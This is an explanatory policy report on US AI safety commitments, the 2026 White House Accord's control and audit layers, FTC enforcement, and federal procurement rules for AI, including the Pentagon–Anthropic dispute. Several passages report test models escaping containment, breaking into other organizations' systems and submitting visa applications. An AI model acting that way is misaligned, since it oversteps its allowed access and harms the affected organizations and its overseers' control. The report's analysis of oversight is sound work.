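Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first promises on July 21, 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. There were eight commitments, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarize. Two of them bear directly on testing:

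- **Red-teaming.** Companies would have both their own staff and outsiders attack their models. The tests would cover weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), hacking, models controlling systems on their own, harm to society and other national security concerns.
- **Information sharing.** Companies would tell governments and one another about safety risks, dangerous or unexpected abilities, and attempts to get around safeguards.

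The other six promises included protecting model weights from theft, paying outsiders who find flaws, and reporting publicly on what models can do and how safe they are.

It was never quite clear which models the promises covered. The July version applied to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If "current" meant July 2023, nearly every major model since then is covered. If it meant the time of each new release, a company in second place could release a very capable model that the promises didn't cover. The September version compared each new model with the same company's best existing one, which is easier to apply.

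The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, and Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not cancel the promises, so as written they still apply.

### Scoring companies on their own documents

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored one point on an indicator if the evidence was sufficient and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

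The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Some of the results most relevant to testing were poor:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
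|---|---|
| Red-team all the listed risks | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Share information with the government | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Join a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |

OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points for sharing information with the government because they had testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to NIST's Consortium, so that point mostly reflects how little the promise required.

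The weakest area was the security of model weights. Eleven companies scored zero, and none met more than two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the average would have been only 21% even if the other five companies had each met two indicators. The next weakest area was paying outsiders to report flaws, at 34%.

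The 53% average measures public evidence that companies kept their promises, so it doesn't mean they broke nearly half of them. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had never promised to publish such evidence. A company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it would score zero on weight security, where silence is easiest to excuse because describing the protections can help someone steal the weights.

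But some of the scoring was generous. Many companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company had done something else inconsistent with the commitment. A company could also earn points for work it would have done without any promise, so a high score is not evidence that the White House changed the company's behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise, fit the kind of company making them, and require public reports on what each company did.

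### What six companies signed in 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Four were chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and Elon Musk signed for xAI, though later White House statements list Musk's company as SpaceX. All of these companies except Musk's had made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft had made them too but did not sign the Accord.

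The signing followed a series of tests that had gone wrong. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems, and Mascellino notes that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. OpenAI had paused training its most powerful models after one escaped containment, according to a headline in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Some technology executives had suggested slowing frontier development.

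The text of the Accord takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of it, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Alignment here means how far a model behaves as its developer intends. The controls should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
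2. An internal team that checks whether the controls are working and has problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer fills a gap because it covers models that developers are still training and testing. The models that broke into other systems in 2026 were at that stage.

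In other respects the Accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its test results or share them with the government, and none specifies a result that should stop a release.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Consistent with Amodei's view, the Accord states that turning its measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and the signatories committed to them regardless.

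### How an outsider could check

A reporter, customer or member of Congress who wanted to know whether a company had kept its word would need different evidence for each layer:

| Layer | Evidence that it exists and works | Who could see it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Written standards, monitoring records, results of drills in which a test model misbehaves on purpose | Company staff, the auditor and the board committee | A common minimum standard |
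| Internal team | Its leader, budget and powers, and a list of problems found and fixed | Mostly company staff | Any rule on how independent the team must be of the people building the model |
| Outside auditor | Its name, its contract and its full report | The company and the auditor | Qualifications, rules on conflicts of interest, a date for finishing, publication |
| Board committee | Its members, its written mandate and its minutes | Directors, and sometimes shareholders | A definition of independence, and any duty to report publicly |

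The ban on hacking is the easiest promise for outsiders to check, because a company may notice when a model has entered its systems. A single break-in would violate the promise if it is read literally. A developer would probably answer that it had promised good controls, not perfect ones, but the word "ensure" makes that answer a little harder to defend.

The internal team can be judged by a test from the 2025 study. Companies also committed in 2023 to "empower" safety teams, and Wang and colleagues gave the point only if a company named such a team and documented that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI failed despite its high overall score. A company that only announced it had formed a team would meet the first requirement but not the second.

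It is easy to confirm that a company hired an auditor, but harder to judge the quality of the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to do an audit or what independence requires. In her examples, a firm examines controls it helped design, or an audit is too narrow to cover the main risks. In either case the company could say truthfully that an outsider had assessed it. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial ties, explain their methods and face outside review of their own work. Her company sells accredited audits of this kind and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap she describes is real. TechSpot likewise found that companies seem free to choose their evaluators and keep the findings private.

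Desai also sees a need for both model testers, who know how models behave and how attackers might use them, and conventional auditors, who know how to check that a company follows its own procedures. A signatory that hired only an accounting firm might get a clean report even though its procedures would never catch a model breaking out of a test.

The board committee may be somewhat easier to check at listed companies such as Meta and Nvidia, which already publish who sits on their main board committees. But those members may not be independent. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace directors, including any who want to delay a model he wants to release.

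### The deadlines set in December

The Accord contained no dates. At the signing, Trump spoke of a board to oversee AI safety but did not say who would sit on it. On October 4, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names among its leaders Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who is one of three vice chairs.

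The task force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, an incident a State Department spokesman described to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Its leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," but did not attach a penalty. On October 15 the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, or until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

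The task force has two projects that could make the promises easier to check. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the Accord. Emil Michael, a defense under secretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. According to a White House account reported by Bloomberg, attendees at the October meeting discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

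On December 3 the task force met the six signatories, who agreed to these dates, as listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announced a plan and timeline for its technical controls |
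| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Dates are a clear improvement, because on January 1 a reporter can ask each company who its auditor is. But their order is odd, because an auditor hired in December may have no agreed standards to audit against until a month later. The board committee could meet on the day those standards take effect and have no audit report to read, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies also promised only to "aim" for that meeting, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

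None of the dates had arrived by December 6. When they do, some announcements may describe work that began long before. For instance, there was already public evidence of outside red-teaming at OpenAI in 2024. The useful comparison will be between what an auditor can see under the Accord and what outside testers could see before it.

### Whether a broken promise is illegal deception

The main federal consumer-protection law, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy the commission adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The commission doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone.

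A voluntary promise can fall under this law. In 2011 Google settled the commission's charges that it had, among other things, falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor, a voluntary program for protecting Europeans' personal data. Once Google told the public that it complied with the program, that claim had to be true.

The AI companies could argue that they made their promises to a president, not to customers. That argument is difficult for signatories of the Accord, which states that companies should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public." According to TechSpot, Zuckerberg also said the Accord was meant to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy.

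A company would have a better defense in arguing that its promises were vague. A court would struggle to decide whether controls were "robust", and a company that said it aimed to hold a meeting, then didn't, has not clearly said anything false. The safety promises of 2023 have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found some of them so broad that they questioned whether such commitments mean much.

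Specific claims of fact would be much riskier for a company. A developer might tell hospitals in January that an independent auditor has checked its controls, when the auditor helped design them or never got access to the monitoring records. That looks like an ordinary deception case, and a hospital could show why the claim mattered to its purchase. So the December deadlines may have accidentally made the Accord more enforceable, because each one gives companies a reason to announce something that can turn out to be false.

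Even if the commission won a case, it usually couldn't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5. It could obtain an order, then seek heavy penalties if the company violated it. Facebook accepted such an order over broken privacy promises. The order became final in 2012, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

The commission is also unlikely to bring a case soon. Ferguson helps lead the task force that negotiated the deadlines, so he is well placed to notice a broken promise, but suing a signatory would reflect badly on an agreement that the president signed. Under the 2025 AI Action Plan, which AGORA reproduces, officials were to review the commission's investigations and orders for any that unduly burden AI innovation. State attorneys general are more likely to sue because they don't answer to the president and states have their own laws against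 deceptive business practices. The commission has brought no known case over either set of promises.

### How far the promises bind

Unlike the executive orders, both sets of promises apply directly to companies, but only to those that chose to make them. A new developer has no commitments under either set, and Amazon and Microsoft have none under the Accord.

No statute requires the promised tests or audits. Consumer-protection law applies to what companies say about their safety work, so it would pose little legal risk to a company that did no testing and made no claims about safety.

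A promise would become a firm legal duty only through a further step, such as a contract that repeats it, a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, or the legislation that the Accord mentions as a possibility.

Neither document sets a penalty for a company that breaks its promises. The company might still get bad publicity, lose customers or anger the White House, and it could be sued if it makes a false statement about its compliance.

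A company can withdraw from its promises by announcing that it is leaving, without the president's signature. Announcing this before it stops the promised work would be legally safer than announcing it afterward, because customers who know that a promise has ended can't easily claim that it misled them.

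## Buying AI: what vendors must document for federal agencies

A company can leave the Accord by announcing its departure, but leaving a federal contract is harder. An agency can require test results in a contract, refuse to buy without them, and end the deal if the vendor stops supplying them. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has set the terms since 2024, along with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies to use. Their rules require a good deal of evidence about accuracy, civil rights and political neutrality, but very little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

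### How a request for papers becomes a duty

An agency that refuses to buy a chatbot without test results is acting as a customer, and the vendor can still sell to others, unlike when a president issues an order to a whole industry.

OMB sends agencies a memorandum, and an agency then writes the memorandum's requirements into its solicitation, the document that invites bids, and into the contract. The vendor has no obligation to meet them until it signs the contract. According to a footnote in OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), known as M-24-18, the memorandum itself creates no rights or obligations for contractors. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls such documents "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn broad principles into procedures officials can follow.

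A vendor that withholds a document it promised in a contract has broken that contract. The agency can terminate for default, which also hurts the vendor in later bids. Lying is riskier because, under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid, if the statement was material to the payment. A developer could therefore owe triple damages for inventing a red-team result in a bid, whereas inventing one for a blog post risks a consumer-protection case.

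Courts limit the policies a president can pursue through federal purchasing. President Clinton lost *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* because his order aimed at contractors that permanently replaced strikers used purchasing to set labor policy. An agency can safely ask for tests of the model it is buying, but also demanding tests of models the vendor sells only to others would look more like regulation.

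### The 2024 memoranda

OMB's first memorandum, M-24-10 of March 2024, covered agencies' own use of AI. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to manage the risks of any AI that affected people's rights or safety, such as a program that helps decide benefit claims. They had to assess its likely impact, test it in realistic conditions and have someone independent evaluate it. Vendors held most of the evidence agencies needed to do this. Agencies that couldn't meet these requirements and had no extension or waiver had to stop using the AI.

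M-24-18, dated September 24, 2024, told agencies how to get documentation from vendors. For AI that affected rights or safety, agencies had to consider asking for eight kinds of information, including performance for different demographic groups, the sources of the training data, and known limitations. Contracts had to give agencies enough access and time to run their own tests, and couldn't bar agencies from disclosing the results. Where practicable, agencies were to test on data the vendor couldn't see, which makes it harder for a vendor to train a model to pass.

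The memorandum also had a section on chatbots and similar products that an agency buys for general use across several offices. Contracts for these had to require the vendor to document:

- how it trained and evaluated the model, including the data and computing it used
- its tests before and after deployment
- the results of red-teaming, including any by outsiders
- what it did about the problems it found
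- the filters and other features that limit harmful or illegal output

This is the only purchasing rule that made red-team results compulsory. But each agency decided which risks the results had to cover, and OMB only "encouraged" it to choose from a list of nine. The list included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information and information security, and a footnote to a third item mentioned deceptive behavior by AI systems. An agency could therefore have asked about all three dangers in the 2023 order, or only about false statements and offensive content.

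The agency's own staff evaluated the vendor's documents. M-24-18 also let them accept the AI Safety Institute's documents on its tests of a model as part of the evidence, so a developer that had volunteered for those tests could use the results to help win a sale.

The memorandum didn't apply to the intelligence agencies, AI that a contractor used incidentally, most research, or common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that suggests text. It also didn't apply to AI in national security systems, where a buyer would have the most reason to worry about hacking. That legal term covers computer systems used in intelligence, military command, weapons and most classified work.

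The red-teaming requirement had little time to work. For AI that affected rights or safety, new contracts had to comply by December 1, 2024. For all other AI, the memorandum covered only solicitations issued or contracts extended on or after March 23, 2025, 180 days after September 24, 2024. OMB replaced the memorandum eleven days later, on April 3.

### The replacements of April 2025

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 but kept parts of its approach. It merged AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one category, "high-impact AI". Agencies must still test these systems before using them, assess their impact and monitor them afterward. If an agency can't adequately reduce a system's risks, it must stop using the system. The rules again exclude national security systems.

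If an agency can't see a model's code or data, it can test the product by sending it questions and studying the answers. That may be enough to find out whether a chatbot misreads disability claims, but it reveals much less about how the model could help a skilled attacker if its safeguards were removed.

OMB's purchasing memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, changed more. It focuses mainly on price, competition, control of government data, and avoiding dependence on a single vendor. It also directs agencies to favor American AI. The White House advertised the removal of "burdensome agency reporting requirements". Contracts for high-impact AI must still let agencies carry out the required tests, but the memorandum no longer requires red-team results or includes the list of nine risks.

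### The neutrality order and its paperwork

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It set two principles for large language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

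OMB turned the order into paperwork that December. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, an agency must request four things from anyone selling it a language model:

1. The acceptable-use policy, in which the developer sets out permitted and forbidden uses.
2. A model, system or data card. These summaries often describe the training, the known risks and the scores on standard tests.
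3. Guides or tutorials for users.
4. A way for users to complain about answers that break the two principles, which can be as simple as an email address.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the vendor's bias tests and their methods. One method is to compare the model's answers to paired prompts, such as the same request about a politician from each party. The agency can also ask about the hidden instructions that steer the model, its content filters, any training done abroad, and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. These optional items include red-teaming, but only as a way to find bias.

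The order is about political bias, which probably explains why OMB's list omits weapons. Agencies may still receive some evidence about them, because the largest developers often report tests for biological and hacking risks in their system cards. But a developer can leave those results out and still meet the requirement to supply a card. OMB also lets an agency use the documents more broadly when it compares bids, if the solicitation explains how. An agency could give extra credit for good evidence about dangerous abilities, but M-26-04 doesn't require it to.

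Agencies review vendors' documentation themselves, and much of it is based on the vendors' own testing. Merve Hickok, writing for Lawfare, criticized the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to change those contracts only where practicable, though they should do so before using an option to extend one. Agencies often buy a model through a reseller, which can supply only the information the developer is willing to share.

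OMB advises agencies to make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment" so that they can terminate a contract for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. This wording would also help the government in a false-claims case, although a court would consider whether the requirement had really mattered to the agency.

M-26-04 exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to apply its principles to them too. It also exempts models under free, open-source licenses and a contractor's incidental use of AI for office work. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB extends it.

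### GSA's contract clause

An OMB memorandum leaves each agency to draft its own wording. GSA wanted a standard clause that buyers could put straight into contracts. On March 6, 2026, it published a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which would have gone into every GSA contract for AI capabilities. The draft came after what Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

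After industry objected, GSA published a narrower version of its proposed clause on June 17, limited to language models that handle government data (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The revision drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had complaints, including about the neutrality wording (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

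GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its normal purchasing regulations for a whole class of contracts, which it can use without first finishing a formal rule. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. A formal rulemaking is due to follow, but GSA has given no dates. The clause was still in force as a deviation in late November, according to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026).

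The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. That includes document and office software with AI in it, some of which was exempt in 2024. The clause doesn't apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. Because it is part of GSA's own purchasing rules, it also doesn't govern contracts that the Defense Department writes for itself.

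The required paperwork mostly concerns data and subcontractors. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists documented checks on subcontractors, signed statements from them, and guidance for the agency on setting up the model properly. The vendor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. It must report within seven days any change that significantly weakens the model's safeguards, makes its answers less truthful or increases their bias.

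GSA has dropped most of the neutrality language from its AI contract terms. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA removed the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and that vendors now need only make "reasonable efforts" to produce factual, objective answers. M-26-04 still requires contract terms on both truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, so an agency may have to add its own terms.

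The most useful part of the clause for testing is the government's right to run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and any other factors it chooses. An agency could read that broadly enough to include a hacking test. Zava also points out that when a vendor changes models, the clause lets the buyer access and test the new one. But the government doesn't have to use these rights, and a product offered for sale has often reached the public already. A buyer's tests can therefore keep a bad model out of a government office, but they often come too late to find its dangers before release.

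The government can suspend its use of a model at any time. If it terminates an order for cause, the vendor may have to pay the cost of removing the product, up to 25% of the order's value. Some earlier critics were relieved when the clause came out but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

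### What the papers are evidence of

Vendors may put all three kinds of evidence in one system card, which makes them easy to mix up. A bias score doesn't show whether a model can help make a pathogen, and a model that is accurate and fair can also be very good at breaking into computers.

| Rule | Dangerous abilities | Accuracy and rights | Political neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 | No specific request | Impact assessments and realistic tests | Nothing |
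| M-24-18 | Red-team results required, but weapons topics only encouraged | Performance tests, including by demographic group | Nothing specific |
| M-25-21 and M-25-22 | No specific request | Tests and monitoring of high-impact AI | Nothing |
| M-26-04 | Nothing beyond what the developer puts in its card | Optional scores for accuracy and honesty | Optional bias tests |
| GSA clause | The government may assess "safety" | The government may assess truthfulness | The government may assess ideological content |

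This pattern has a reasonable justification. An agency that buys a chatbot to summarize letters needs to know that the summaries are right. Its staff are unlikely to use the chatbot to make nerve gas, and its purchasing officers couldn't judge a test of whether someone else might. CAISI and the national laboratories are better placed to judge such tests. But agencies wouldn't need to judge the science to ask a vendor to show that a test took place. M-24-18 came close to this by letting agencies accept the AI Safety Institute's documents. No later memorandum is known to have made a government test a condition of purchase.

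### One chatbot, three bids

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot built on its own frontier model. A civilian department wants it for staff in several offices, including caseworkers who will use it to help decide benefit claims. The department signs the first contract in December 2024, then issues new solicitations in late December 2025 and November 2026, the last one for a GSA contract. The stricter rules apply all three times because the caseworkers' use affects people's rights.

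| Bid | Main rules | Papers due from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | M-24-10, M-24-18 | Training and evaluation records; test and red-team results; fixes made; description of filters; evidence the department needs on performance and rights |
| December 2025 | M-25-21, M-25-22, M-26-04 | Acceptable-use policy; model, system or data card; user guides; complaint channel; evidence for high-impact tests; bias tests if asked |
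| November 2026 | The 2025 rules and the GSA clause | Everything from 2025; records of checks on subcontractors; setup guidance; later notices of violations and weakened safeguards |

In 2024, vendors had to provide their red-team results, but the purchasing agency decided whether those results must cover biology. OMB also encouraged the submission of an AI Safety Institute report on the model alongside the vendor's own tests. In 2025, a vendor could submit the system card it published when it released the model, which gave the agency only the information the developer had chosen to make public. By 2026, vendors had more to sign and more to report later, but they still did not have to document any tests for weapons or hacking.

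The first bid would have needed much less documentation if it had not involved caseworkers. M-24-18 did not yet apply to purchases made in December 2024, so it would not have required any of these documents for a general office chatbot.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government's most forceful use of its buying power so far came from the dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance in which Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act. It had nothing to do with test evidence. The Defense Department wanted contract terms that allowed "all lawful purposes". When Anthropic refused, the government told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk.

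A customer that dislikes a vendor's terms can normally buy from someone else. The label went further by also barring the Pentagon's contractors from using Claude. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in two courts, which ruled differently.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that its designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. In her view, the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing its position in the negotiations. She blocked the designation, the instruction to agencies across the government to cut ties with Anthropic, and an attempt to stop military contractors from doing even unrelated business with the company,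 according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another provider.

The second case was narrower and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. It concerned an exclusion under a 2018 supply chain security law, which lets agencies keep out products that someone might use to sabotage or manipulate government systems. On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in continued use of Claude in its systems, by either the department or its contractors. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also rejected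 the free-speech argument, finding that the Pentagon acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation.

The two rulings overlap only in part. Both let the Pentagon stop buying Claude, and the appeals court's decision also lets it keep Claude out of the systems that contractors run for it. Judge Lin's ruling bars the Pentagon from cutting a company off from business unrelated to the military. The courts disagree on motive, with Judge Lin seeing punishment for speech and the appeals court majority in Washington seeing a dispute over terms. Anthropic said after the September ruling that it was considering further review, so the question may not be settled.

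The appeals court's reasoning could help an agency that wanted test evidence. If the Pentagon may exclude a model because its restrictions make it unreliable for military work, it should easily be able to reject one whose developer won't show how it behaves under attack. That would be an ordinary purchasing decision and wouldn't require the 2018 law. In this case, though, the Pentagon used its position to press a developer to loosen its limits. A military buyer wants a model that follows instructions, but the public may have an interest in some of the model's refusals. M-26-04 requires civilian agencies to collect acceptable-use policies, which contain similar restrictions, and GSA's clause overrides any vendor terms that conflict with it.

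The dispute also shows that an agency can lose out when it uses its buying power to press a vendor. Anthropic gave up the business rather than change its terms, and the Pentagon lost a model it had already built into its systems. A developer with plenty of private customers can afford to refuse an agency's demand, especially if meeting it would cost more than the contract is worth.

### How far purchasing binds a vendor

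OMB addresses its memoranda to agencies, while GSA's clause sets duties for contractors directly. Neither covers a developer that doesn't sell to the government, however dangerous its models are.

The documentation requirements have a stronger basis in statute than most of the testing measures. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 required OMB to find a way to align AI contracts with OMB's guidance, and both the Biden and Trump administrations cited it. Congress has not required agencies to ask vendors about weapons or hacking risks.

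A vendor becomes bound by the documentation requirements when it signs the contract. A vendor that refuses to sign loses the sale and, as the Anthropic case shows, could also be excluded from other companies' military work.

OMB can replace one memorandum with another, as it did in 2025, and GSA can rescind its deviation without asking for comments, but a signed contract can stay in force after the policy behind it changes. A vendor that agreed in December 2024 to provide red-team results still had to provide them after OMB dropped the requirement, unless the agency waived the obligation.
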